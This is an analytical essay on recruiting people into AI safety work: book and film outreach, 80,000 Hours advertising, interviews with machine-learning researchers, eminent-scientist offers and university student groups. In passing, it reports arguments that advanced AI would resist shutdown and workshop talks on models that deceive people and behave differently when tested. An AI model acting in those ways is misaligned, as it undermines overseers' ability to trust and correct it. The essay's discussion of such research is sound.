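*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a *New York Times* bestseller. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which mainly did technical research until about 2022 and then turned to warning the public and governments. MIRI (2025) describes the book as the focus of that effort during the year. In its newsletter, MIRI calls the launch a success, and by December it was spending more of its time with policymakers in Washington. The book's main purpose was not to recruit researchers, so a lack of recruits would not make it a failure.

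Donations are easier to count. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports that the fundraiser raised about $3.4 million, the best result in its history but only 56% of its target. The book may well have helped, but this was MIRI's first fundraiser since 2019, concern about AI had grown enormously in between, and nearly half the total came from donors who matched other people's gifts.

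One study has directly measured how the book's argument affects an audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey before and after the event.

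The survey asked people twice how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the change look bigger than it was. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it, but a group that small could easily have produced a different result by chance.

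The study shows that a one-hour talk with questions can shift the views of people who are new to the subject, at least immediately afterward. One of its two authors gave the talk, nobody followed up with the audience, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The makeup of the audience is also useful information for recruiters. Although the talk was at Harvard, only 13 of the 89 people were students or postdocs, and another 13 were retired. Most were already worried, with a median risk estimate of 50%, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The open invitation, which had an alarming title, had mostly drawn concerned people from outside the university.

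Other books have had measurable effects on a smaller scale. In the month after 80,000 Hours released a new edition of its career guide in 2023, sign-ups to its newsletter more than tripled from the month before. Over the next six months, people spent about 30% more time on its website each week. Subscribing is at least a step towards further contact, although some of the increase in sign-ups must have come from publicity around the launch.

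A film has provided similar evidence. *The AI Doc*, a documentary by Daniel Roher, opened on 27 March 2026 and came out on home video less than three weeks later, according to the film-industry data site The Numbers. The film directs viewers to a website where they can get involved, and Slashdot reported that 6,948 people had signed up by early April. That is more than six times McAleese's 2025 estimate of the number of people working on AI safety. But signing up takes a minute, and only a small share of these people are likely to have the skills or the wish to do research.

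### When 80,000 Hours checked who its advertising attracted

The best evidence on whether mass reach brings in suitable people comes from advertising. Over two and a half years, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, enough to make 30 films like its first. The campaign reached hundreds of millions of people and succeeded by the usual measures. Newsletter subscribers doubled from 279,000 at the end of 2022 to 563,000 at the end of 2024, and results met or exceeded expectations on average.

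In the second quarter of 2025, 80,000 Hours reviewed the campaign's impact and concluded that it was not attracting particularly promising users as cheaply as hoped. It cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million and put more effort into its own content, starting with video. The review doesn't include the cost per promising user, so outsiders can't tell how disappointing the result was. The films may not have the same weakness, since someone who watches a documentary for ten minutes has shown more interest than someone who scrolls past an advertisement. But 80,000 Hours discovered the problem only by looking beyond subscriber counts, which it had not yet done for its films.

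Applications to 80,000 Hours for career advice rose from 5,663 in 2022 to 9,444 in 2024, but the number of calls fell from 1,423 to 1,317. The organisation raised its standards for accepting people, and a shortage of advisers was the main limit on growth. Those who got a call rated its usefulness at 6.03 out of 7, compared with 5.88 before. Advertising may have helped 80,000 Hours choose better people to advise, but the ratings can't show this because they measure callers' satisfaction, not their promise.

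The job board shows both a benefit and a drawback of reaching a wide audience. In its survey of 91 organisations, 80,000 Hours learned of about 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people who came through the board made up about a fifth of the top candidates. Employers also received more weak candidates than in 2024, which 80,000 Hours describes as some dilution of quality, but their median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10. This suggests that most employers could tolerate the extra weak applicants. The survey can't show whether the weaker applicants came from the films, the advertisements or somewhere else.

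While expanding into video, 80,000 Hours also moved towards targeted recruitment. It began offering calls to talented people who might soon contribute to AI safety, and in 2023 it restarted a service that sends employers lists of suitable candidates. By mid-2025 it had carried out 491 searches and knew of 24 placements in which those searches had made some difference. The placements are far fewer than the 10 million views, but each one is a person in a job. One reason 80,000 Hours gave for restarting the service was that it now knew about many more people's careers. Some of those people had probably first found it through a podcast, article or advertisement.

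## What persuades established machine-learning researchers?

An established researcher could contribute much more to AI safety than a beginner. A professor of machine learning already has the skills that a fellowship tries to teach, and can pass them on to doctoral students. Other academics will read a colleague's paper more readily than an outsider's essay. Professors can also tell whether an experiment supports its conclusion, so they could mentor in programmes such as MATS, which are short of mentors.

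The main argument against recruiting professors is that most of them won't change topic very much. Their grants and their students' theses commit them to an agenda for years. Conferences reward results that reviewers can check, which favours problems in present systems over questions about future ones. A grant to a university laboratory might also fund work that the laboratory would have done anyway under another name. For example, a group that studies why image classifiers fail on unusual pictures could describe the same project as AI safety. If a funder pays $100,000 a year for a doctoral student, and three-quarters of the student's work would have happened anyway, each additional year of safety research costs $400,000. Relabelling may also have inflated the growth in safety papers that Silva counted.

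### Gates's interviews

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, who later founded Arkose, interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML. In each interview, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were divided on both. Some sceptics expected engineers to solve these problems in the normal course of development, or testers to catch them before release.

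Hardly anyone worried about these risks without first believing that very general AI would arrive. About 22% said it never would, most often because they couldn't see how the progress up to then would lead to it. ChatGPT came out eight months later, and progress since then has weakened that reason for doubt, whether or not field-builders contacted the people who held it.

Of the 55 researchers who answered a question about doing alignment research themselves, 13 were potentially interested. Gates tended not to ask the most sceptical people, so the true share was probably lower. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or need an incentive or a specific research question. Many of the others had different priorities or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. Gates concluded that recruiters should offer concrete projects close to a researcher's current work.

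Five or six months later, Gates contacted 86 of the researchers again, and 82 replied. About half said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or roughly a dozen people, had done something new at work because of it. None of that dozen had said during the interview that they would be interested in alignment research, so a recruiter who followed up only with people who expressed interest would have missed all of them. Saying during the interview that they had changed their mind about something was a better sign, as it was associated with a lasting effect on their beliefs.

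### A test of eight introductions

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, then had about 28 researchers read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. They chose the researchers at random from authors at the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. Everyone received the same items in the same order and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, agreed with it and found it informative. The table ranks the items by the three ratings combined, from most to least preferred.

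| Author | Subject | Place in reading order |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | How AI systems change in kind as they grow | 3 |
| Vael Gates | What the interviewed researchers think about AI risk | 7 |
| Sam Bowman | Why language researchers should engage with safety | 2 |
| John Schulman | Frequent arguments about alignment | 8 |
| Stuart Russell | A short overview of the problem | 1 |
| Paul Christiano | Current directions in alignment research | 6 |
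| Ajeya Cotra | How deep learning could produce misaligned systems | 5 |
| Joe Carlsmith | Why power-seeking AI could be an existential risk | 4 |

Steinhardt's essays averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, where 4 is neutral. One reader calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance about 29% of the time. Carlsmith's talk scored lowest for liking and informativeness, and tied with Cotra's essay for lowest on agreement. Carlsmith's talk was fourth in the reading order and Gates's was seventh, so tiredness doesn't explain the ranking.

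Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material by machine-learning researchers to more philosophical work. In written comments, participants said they disliked speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence. Gates and Burns thought the three lowest-ranked items were excellent, as did many effective altruists, so field-builders' taste was a poor guide to what this audience would like.

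It is less clear that authorship made the difference. Christiano's talk came sixth although he is a machine-learning researcher, while Gates, who isn't one, came second. Participants could see the authors' names, so they may have been responding partly to reputation, and one reader suggested repeating the test with the names swapped. Participants also knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, although Gates thought they were quite willing to criticise.

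### Appeal or argument?

Field-builders disagreed about how to use the ranking. Some planned to send researchers Steinhardt's essays from then on. One argued that people who begin by thinking about how AI changes as it grows may be more open months later to arguments about catastrophe, or may arrive at those arguments themselves. Another went further and said there was too little time to insist on sound arguments if other arguments convinced more people.

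Their opponents pointed out that Steinhardt's essays barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim that AI threatens human existence, so a typical researcher might enjoy them and carry on as before. The pilot did not measure whether a text changed anyone's mind, so an essay on an unrelated subject could have won. One reader of Gates and Burns worried that gentler introductions would lead people to work on topics with little bearing on the most serious risks.

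The opponents' most serious objection was that bad arguments for AI risk win over people who can't tell the arguments are bad. A field that recruited this way would fill up with poor judges of arguments, and alignment researchers spend much of their time looking for flaws in plausible ones.

This is a good reason to avoid misleading arguments, but a much weaker reason to avoid accurate essays on less controversial topics, and the person who defended Steinhardt's essays as a first step had never proposed saying anything untrue. The underlying disagreement, on which neither side had data, was whether researchers have to believe in catastrophic risk to do useful work on it. A reliable test for deception in AI models would help whatever its inventor believed, but a researcher who has never accepted the argument about catastrophic risk may choose problems that are easy to publish over ones that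 matter more.

The pilot suggests that a frank introduction can also be popular. Gates's talk discussed alignment and existential risk throughout, and researchers liked it about as much as Steinhardt's essays. But the talk was mainly about other researchers' opinions, which may have made it unusually interesting to this audience.

Another critic thought Gates and Burns wrongly assumed that the arguments were correct and only needed better framing. If knowledgeable researchers reject an argument, the critic said, field-builders should find out why. Gates replied that the interviews had covered many of the researchers' reasons, and that someone with selfish goals might rationally keep doing ordinary AI research even if the risk were high.

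The results are now four years old, and recruiters have much more of the evidence participants wanted. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) describes talks on evidence that leading AI models already deceive people and behave differently when they detect a test. Researchers who called the subject speculative in 2022 could now run experiments on it.

### Advice and workshops

Arkose turned Gates's approach into a regular service, tailoring its calls to each person's expertise as the interviewed researchers had wanted. It could also introduce people to 41 AI safety experts, and 114 participants set goals for staff to check on later. But 96% of participants had only one call, so most of the effect had to come from a single conversation.

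In its 2025 funding appeal, Arkose said that speeding up a professor's move into AI safety by one to three months would be "a great outcome". By that standard, a call costing about $1,000 doesn't have to succeed often. MATS pays its fellows about $6,900 a month. If one call in seven brought a professor into full-time safety work a month earlier, each extra month would cost about as much as a fellow's monthly stipend. If the professor spent only a tenth of their time on safety, the equivalent of a full-time month would cost ten times as much.

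Arkose surveyed participants again after six months and says that they took various concrete steps, but it withheld individual successes for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the calls produced research. Several funders said that Arkose was close to meeting their standard but gave little explanation for turning it down. Arkose guessed that they may have feared that poor outreach would make senior people less interested. That would be damaging because there are few such people and they talk to one another.

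Gates stopped running Arkose to become head of community at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research and brings researchers together. According to FAR.AI's *Events*, it has held alignment workshops in seven cities, most recently Seoul in July 2026. It often schedules them around the big machine-learning conferences, when many researchers are already in town. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports more than 150 participants the day before ICLR, and the San Diego workshop had over 300 just before NeurIPS that December.

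These figures show that many researchers will spend a day or two on the subject, but not how many are new to it. The praise FAR.AI publishes is from people such as Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who already directs AI safety at Google DeepMind. A newcomer's account, *My First AI Safety Workshop*, describes three or four scheduled one-to-one meetings a day in London and many unplanned conversations. The writer found the other participants welcoming and thought it helped that the organisers had been selective. Workshops like this may be better at turning existing interest into collaboration than at persuading sceptics, who have little reason to apply.

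### Paying the most eminent people to switch

Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, suggested offering people such as the mathematician Terence Tao around $5 million to work on alignment for a year. The offer could go to every winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, or to anyone leading alignment researchers would choose for a "dream team". Those who accepted would start with a two-week retreat and continue only if interested.

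Five million dollars would also cover the stipends and computing budgets, though not the housing or supervision, of about 115 MATS fellows for 12 weeks each, or almost 27 years of work in total. The eminent scientist's year would have to be worth more than that. Someone who believes research output is heavy-tailed might still choose the scientist, but only if the scientist's ability carries over to the new subject.

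One objection is that money won't motivate such people, who are mostly comfortable already and work on what interests them. Eliezer Yudkowsky said MIRI would "absolutely" pay Tao if he wanted to work on alignment. But Yudkowsky's advisers had all said that people at Tao's level can't be paid to work on problems that don't interest them, and he thought experience with ordinary professors had confirmed this. Colbourn replied that few of these people have had a serious offer, and that a mathematician could spend the money on scholarships or a new institute. The hedge fund Renaissance Technologies has hired leading mathematicians, and the Chinese technology company Huawei has recruited four Fields medallists, though the medallists kept working on subjects very close to their earlier research.

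Yudkowsky also doubted that famous scientists would be good at alignment research. They usually made their names in fields where they could quickly find out whether a result was right. Alignment provides much less of this feedback, so a newcomer might not recognise the hard part of the problem or tell good work from bad, and most funders couldn't either. Colbourn accepted that success in one field may not transfer to another, citing Michael Jordan's failure to become a top baseball player. Colbourn also saw a significant risk that the fellows would make AI more capable, but still thought the idea was worth trying.

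It never got one. Before publishing, Colbourn privately approached people well placed to run the fellowship, but none was willing to take it on. In 2022 P., an anonymous LessWrong user, drafted an email to Tao and asked for comments. Readers found it pushy, and several thought Tao would pay more attention to a colleague or friend. P. held off on sending it after hearing that someone with a better chance would contact Tao soon, and nobody in the discussion later reported a result.

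A less extravagant approach did succeed with Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who already knew about alignment. He had said he would need an absorbing technical problem to draw him in. Readers of his blog then asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment, which led to an offer from Jan Leike of OpenAI. Aaronson joined the company for a year in 2022. Public writing, questions from strangers and a personal offer all played a part, so his move can't be credited to broad outreach or targeted recruitment alone.

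### Who moved in 2026, and why?

The clearest recent case is Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI. Rieger (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, reports that he joined to work on AI safety, which he considers the most important question of our time. He thought an AI company was the best place for him to do that work. In September he announced that he had co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in the San Francisco Bay Area and would be its scientific director.

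AI progress seems to have persuaded him more than any recruiter did. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* says he had watched AI develop with growing concern for a decade. In 2025, a year before his move, he co-wrote a paper classifying the ways AI might kill all or nearly all of humanity.

AI progress also gave him less reason to stay in pure mathematics. In *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI*, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026) quotes him as saying he doesn't think his profession will continue in its present form. He had also written that his main research area would disappear if someone proved the general form of one conjecture. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that he had stopped accepting graduate students who weren't engaging with AI. Colbourn's fellowship was meant to compensate people for leaving work they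 loved, but such compensation matters less to a mathematician who expects AI to take over much of that work.

Cohen reports that he wants to apply the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to AI. Like the researchers Gates interviewed, he has found a version of the problem that suits his existing skills. Rieger quotes a machine-learning professor who compared the move to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager", but that criticism would be fair only if he were giving up mathematics.

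Tao has seen the same progress and responded differently. In April 2026, UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI* (2026) announced that he was part of a team building AI tools for mathematics under a three-year contract. In September, Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, who accepted that language models can now solve major open problems but objected to the way AI companies were pursuing these problems. AI progress can thus make an eminent scientist pay attention to AI without making catastrophic risk their main concern.

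One famous case can't show what persuades most senior researchers, and those who considered switching but decided against it rarely make the news. Silva's figures add useful evidence. Arkose's 311 calls are far too few to explain the roughly 1,300 safety papers from 2025. Even if many of those papers are relabelled work or come from students, most of the growth must have other causes, such as better models to study, more jobs and more money. Personal contact may still affect which problems people choose once they are interested.

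AI companies are also well placed to make offers to senior people. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a new Anthropic residency that pays established technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months. It resembles Colbourn's short fellowship in format, but a frontier AI company hosts it.

Tsimerman's institute will test whether an eminent recruit brings in others. It plans to teach mathematicians the existing theories of AI safety through seminars and working groups, and its first full research semester begins in January 2027. He told Be Giant that mathematicians are comfortable with problems for which nobody yet has the right ideas, and he sees making superintelligence safe as one of them. Yudkowsky objected that people who succeed in mathematics won't necessarily recognise good ideas in alignment. The institute's first papers should provide some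 evidence on who is right.

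## Should student recruitment concentrate on elite universities?

Established researchers are hard to recruit, so most field-builders focus on students. In the 2023 survey, people in the field named university groups as an influence more often than anything else. The first groups were mostly at famous universities, and field-builders disagree about whether this used scarce organisers well or missed good people elsewhere.

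### Where the first groups were

The focus on elite universities began with effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave extra support to 19 student groups at 16 "focus universities", all but one of them in the United States or Britain. It chose the universities mainly for their record of producing influential graduates, such as Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists. Under its Campus Specialist programme, the Centre offered American organisers with no work experience $66,900 to $80,000 a year to build up a group at one of these universities. It told them they might manage a budget of several million dollars within three years. The Centre's groups team spent about half of its attention on focus universities, which received less than half of the Centre's grants to groups. The Centre closed the programme in 2022 and directed applicants to Open Philanthropy.

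AI safety groups grew out of this network. In mid-2022 an organiser counted 16 university groups with substantial AI safety activities, when there were more than 80 effective altruism groups. The list included Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, but also Warwick and Georgia Tech. By November there were about 30 AI safety groups.

In July 2023 the *Washington Post* published a report on these groups. It described wealthy donors "recruiting an army of elite college students" and counted new AI safety groups on about 20 campuses. Much of it was about Stanford, where Open Philanthropy had given two professors more than $1.5 million to start a research initiative on threats to human survival. Gabriel Mukobi, a student who had helped to found Stanford's AI safety group the previous summer, planned to recruit widely among students and move the most promising ones towards careers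 in the field, while avoiding AI professors who didn't share the group's concerns. The group used broad outreach, though only within one elite university. Mukobi emailed Stanford's student mailing lists and offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction. About 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses.

According to the report, student leaders could earn up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance, and their groups could claim up to $100,000 a year in expenses. The terms on Open Philanthropy's own page were less generous. American undergraduates received $45,000 to $80,000 only if they organised full-time, and group expenses commonly ran from $2,000 to $40,000. Most organisers worked 15 hours a week or less. By late 2024 the usual rate for part-time American undergraduates was $21 to $27 an hour, so working 15 hours a week over a 30-week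 academic year would have paid roughly $9,500 to $12,000. That is still a lot for running a student club, which most students do unpaid.

Open Philanthropy's fellowship was also less exclusive than the *Post*'s account implied, since organisers at any university could apply. Open Philanthropy reports giving about $5.9 million to organisers from 2022 to 2024, and names more than 100 universities and local groups. Five are in Africa, three in Latin America and two in India. The list includes effective altruism groups. It doesn't show how much each place received, so much of the money may have gone to a few campuses.

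### The present spread

Undergraduate organisers can no longer get this pay. Rose (2024) announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that Open Philanthropy would stop offering it to new applicants after December, but would still pay graduate students and cover group expenses. In 2025 Open Philanthropy handed over most of its funding of AI safety groups to Kairos. According to Kairos, a new group now gets $500 to start with, and more once its organisers have drawn up a budget with a mentor.

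In autumn 2025 Kairos supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries. By 2026 it had more than 100 per semester, up from 15 when it began. It planned to pay regional organisers who would each serve several groups, and to start more groups at "top universities".

The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, began looking for students to found those groups in 2026. It calculated that only 37 of the top 100 American universities had one. Its staff search LinkedIn, Reddit and online chat communities for possible founders, then assess their knowledge, motivation and free time in a short call. The initiative's 36 priority universities include Duke and the University of Pennsylvania, but also Ohio State, two historically Black institutions (Howard and Spelman) and several small colleges. This is a much broader idea of a strong university than the Centre's, although all 36 are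 in the United States.

The list also shows how easily student groups disappear. The *Post* reported in 2023 that New York University had an AI safety group, but three years later the university was on the list of those without one. Nine of the 36 universities on the list had received Open Philanthropy money for some kind of student group between 2022 and 2024. Even Stanford's effective altruism group, which produced several of the movement's leading figures, shrank to one active member for a few years after its organisers graduated.

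### The case for concentration

Claire Zabel, who made grants for Open Philanthropy, told the Centre that top universities "may be the single best overall situation" for recruitment. Zabel knew of nowhere else with so many extremely gifted people, many of whom would become influential, at the age when they were most open to new values and careers. The Centre added that a recent graduate can organise well at their old university because they know its culture, professors and other student groups.

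The Centre's main evidence came from Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey. By the survey's measure of influence, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55% of the impact of all local groups. Cambridge students also started BlueDot, and Stanford students started MATS. These results don't show what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere. Effective altruism began at Oxford, so that group had a long head start. The survey also relied on well-connected advisers, which favoured established groups.

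The argument about density is stronger. One reader of the Centre's plan estimated that students at the best American universities score about one standard deviation higher on the SAT, the main admissions test, than students at the fiftieth-best. As an invented example, suppose that the same gap applies to research ability, that an elite university has 5,000 students and a large one has 40,000, and that ability follows a bell curve with the same spread at both. The table shows how many students at each university would exceed two possible thresholds, measured in standard deviations from the large university's average.

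| Threshold | Elite university | Large university |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% (about 790 students) | 2.3% (about 910) |
| 3 | 2.3% (about 114) | 0.13% (about 54) |

An organiser who meets 200 students at random would find about 32 above the lower threshold at the elite university and five at the large one. The elite university's advantage grows as the threshold rises, so someone who thinks only a few exceptional researchers matter has more reason to favour elite universities. Yet in total, the large university has more students above the lower threshold than the elite university, and nearly half as many above the higher one.

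The advantage also shrinks if the organiser can find the strongest students directly. Another reader pointed out that the honours college at Penn State has SAT scores similar to Princeton's and about half as many undergraduates. An organiser at Penn State could start with the honours college, or with advanced courses in machine learning. Penn State is one of the 36 universities on the 2026 list.

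Elite universities already have groups, so the decision now is where to place the next organiser. Suppose a second organiser at the elite university would reach another 10% of its suitable students. To do better, a first organiser at the large university would need to reach more than 9% of the students above the lower threshold, or more than 21% of those above the higher one. That seems achievable for the only group on campus. The density argument is therefore a much stronger reason for having started groups at Stanford and Harvard than for adding staff there today.

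The choice of organiser may matter as much as the choice of university. Bergal and Zabel, explaining Open Philanthropy's programme in 2022, reported large differences in results even among the top universities, and suggested that moderate differences in the quality of organisers could explain them. They thought it would be worth raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour if this made the group five percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of median. For an organiser working 450 hours a year, the raise costs $6,750. This implies they were willing to pay about $135,000 a year for each additional very strong group.

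Open Philanthropy had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organisers it had evaluated directly. Bergal preferred organisers who understood the subject and reasoned honestly about it to those who were merely ambitious, because an ambitious organiser with a weak grasp of the ideas can put off more people. By the density argument, this risk is greater at elite universities, since a bad organiser at MIT would put off more potential researchers than the same person at an average college.

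Some defenders of elite recruitment also argue that students at elite universities can more often afford to explore AI safety, because they have savings or family support. A career in the field is less secure than one in medicine or teaching, and a student with $50,000 of debt may be unable to spend several unpaid hours a week exploring it. They are right about this, but paying poorer students would be a better response than concentrating on elite universities.

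### Who gets left out?

Recruiting at a few expensive universities selects for family background as well as ability. A critic of this approach cited a report in Oxford's student newspaper that only 20% of Oxford students had a job, compared with 57% nationally. Oxford discourages undergraduates from relying on paid work, and the critic calculated that even the maximum student loan left them £2,000 to £5,000 short each year. Some students from poor families manage, but others who are just as able study elsewhere or never apply.

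Ending undergraduate pay made organising harder for the same students. Rose reported that the money had motivated organisers and increased their hours, and that a few could not have organised without it. But organisers said that other students often took a mildly or moderately negative view of the payments, and it is awkward to defend your own salary while arguing for an unfamiliar idea.

A reader objected that employers treat organising experience as a qualification, so unpaid organising favours people whose families can support them. The reader proposed paying only organisers with financial need, at ordinary student wages. At $15 an hour for ten hours a week over 30 weeks, each would earn $4,500 a year. Paying 100 organisers would cost $450,000 a year, less than 2% of the $25 million a year that Kairos now receives from Coefficient Giving.

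Recruiting at elite universities can also attract people who want prestige, since admissions offices select for ambition more reliably than for concern about other people. Bergal and Zabel worried about a similar problem with generous pay for organisers. They thought it would draw in students who cared little about the work, and that funders would struggle to notice because a group's results are hard to measure. But they had also heard of promising people who turned down organising because it paid too little.

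Public suspicion is harder to weigh. In the *Post*'s report, the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru said that concern about rogue AI had "hijacked" the conversation about AI's existing harms. Paul Edwards, one of the two Stanford professors, worried that the movement judged its own ideas on online forums, cutting out academic experts. Gebru's objection is to the focus on rogue AI, so it would apply wherever the groups were based. But recruiting at elite universities makes such criticism more damaging, because critics can portray worry about AI as the hobby of rich donors and privileged students.

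Hardly anyone in the field has published figures on whether elite graduates do better work once hired. Someone who had screened thousands of applicants at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, saw no link between an elite education and performance on its tests or in its jobs. After a colleague doubted this, the screener checked and found that 13 of the 41 researchers and executives (32%) had studied or worked at one of the world's top 25 universities, while 22% of effective altruists had attended a top-20 university. That might suggest a modest advantage for elite graduates, but with only 41 people the difference could easily be chance, and the two figures use different lists of universities. MATS could do a much better test by using its own records to compare mentors' ratings of fellows from different universities.

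### What research on missed talent shows

Studies of mathematicians and inventors offer better evidence that fields lose talented people. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers. All contestants get the same problems, so their scores measure ability regardless of where they later studied. Contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications and receive 56% fewer citations than equally talented contestants from rich countries, which implies about a third fewer citations per paper.

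The comparison may understate the loss, because a contestant who reaches a given score with little coaching may well have more natural ability than one who had years of it. But some of the missing mathematicians may be doing other useful work. Mother Jones' *Too Much of the World's Math Talent Is Going to Waste* quotes Agarwal and Gaule as saying that contestants from developing countries were slightly more likely to take doctorates in other subjects, but not by nearly enough to make up the difference. They could not rule out valuable careers outside research. UPEN, a network of British universities, reports Agarwal and Gaule's estimate that bringing such people fully into science could raise the world's production of knowledge by 10% or more.

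These results count against a narrow focus on elite universities, but they don't favour broad outreach over targeted recruitment. UPEN also notes that half of all Fields medallists since 1990 had won Olympiad medals as teenagers. A recruiter who wanted exceptional mathematicians could write to Olympiad medallists in every country, which would be highly targeted but ignore university prestige. This approach would still miss anyone whose school never entered them for a contest, and talent for contest problems may not carry over to research on AI systems.

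Family background matters within rich countries too. *Who becomes an inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes, and early test scores explained relatively little of the gap. Exposure to inventors seemed to matter more, as children who grew up around them were more likely to become inventors, often in the same kind of technology.

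Bell and colleagues found that women and people from disadvantaged families were as scarce among high-impact inventors as among inventors in general. This counts against one possible defense of elite recruitment, that the missing inventors would mostly have been mediocre. If only the weaker candidates had been dropping out, the inventors who remained from these groups should have been unusually good, and so less scarce at the top. Bell and colleagues concluded that there are many "lost Einsteins", who would have made important inventions if they had met inventors as children.

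Exposure is the part of this that applies best to AI safety. A student at Stanford can hardly avoid hearing about AI risk, while a student at a university with no group may never meet anyone who works on it. A university's first group should therefore change more careers per suitable student than a second organiser at Stanford would. But the effect Bell and colleagues describe builds up over a childhood, whereas a student group offers a few weeks of discussion to people already at university. Even at less prestigious American universities, groups come too late for many of the people in the study.

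A different question is whether training at a prestigious university makes someone more productive. In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, Way and colleagues (2019) studied 2,453 early-career computer science professors in the United States and Canada, comparing pairs with similar backgrounds. The prestige of the department where they worked affected how many papers they later published, but the prestige of the department where they had trained did not. Both affected how often other researchers cited them.

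If AI safety works the same way, field-builders should care more about where a recruit will work next than where they studied. A good fellowship or laboratory could give an Ohio State graduate much of what a Harvard graduate already had. But like MATS's data on fellows, the study covers only people who had passed a demanding selection process, so it doesn't show that the average student at each university is equally promising.

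### Are clubs the right form?

Some critics object to student clubs at any university, elite or not. In 2022 one of them argued that it makes little sense to build a community around a cause in which fewer than 1% of members will find jobs. Recent hiring rounds for researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research had drawn about 100 applicants per place. Clubs also spend much of their time on social events and administration. The critic wanted organisers to leave their clubs and build a recruitment service, with online courses and skills workshops shared among many universities.

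People apply for several jobs, so hiring rounds with 100 applicants per place don't mean that only 1% of applicants ever find one. A reader added that the advertisements set few firm requirements, which encourages unqualified people to apply. General AI clubs are popular even though good AI jobs are scarce, and members who never work in the field may still gain useful skills.

Groups also cost little and can get results quickly. At Georgia Tech, a group less than a year old ran an introductory course for 33 students in spring 2022. It recruited them mainly through university mailing lists and offered a free book to anyone who filled in a one-minute form. About 30 of the 33 had no previous involvement with the group, and roughly 15 said afterwards that they planned to work in AI safety. Planning a career in the field is much easier than starting one, and the figures come from an organiser,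 but an online course with no local publicity would probably have missed most of these students. Students without time to run a course can still spend a couple of hours advertising one.

The larger benefit may be that groups prompt members to apply for opportunities. Kairos identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. It had an AI agent search for past participants and then checked each case by hand. The total includes people from SPAR as well as the student groups, and Kairos didn't say how many people had taken part, so we can't tell from it whether the critic's 1% was too low.

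Kairos also thinks its most promising participants now begin useful work within about five to nine months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. That weakens the objection that students will finish their training too late to matter. The time has shortened partly because some participants are leaving university or well-paid jobs to start sooner, which is riskier for people without family money.

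The critic's point about organisers' time still matters, and more so now that undergraduate organisers are no longer paid. A new group costs Kairos little because students do most of the work unpaid. If a capable student spends 450 hours a year booking rooms and ordering pizza, the field loses research or study they might otherwise have done. The Seeding Initiative acknowledges this loss and offers to take over some of the organising at particularly promising groups.

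### Programmes outside the usual centres

Remote programmes already reach more countries than student groups do. According to Kairos, SPAR's autumn 2025 round had 309 participants in 55 countries, while Kairos's student groups were in only 11. SPAR is part-time and online, so someone in Nairobi or São Paulo can work with a mentor in California without a visa or a flight. Local groups still help by telling people about SPAR.

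Bergal and Zabel were willing to accept less experienced organisers in places far from the field's centres. Fewer people there have heard the arguments, so spreading them does more good, and a better organiser is less likely to come along soon. Open Philanthropy set pay outside the United States and Britain according to local living costs, which should make a group in a poorer country cheaper to fund. Its published list includes groups at universities in Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria, Zimbabwe, South Africa, Brazil, Chile and India, but does not cover what their members went on to do.

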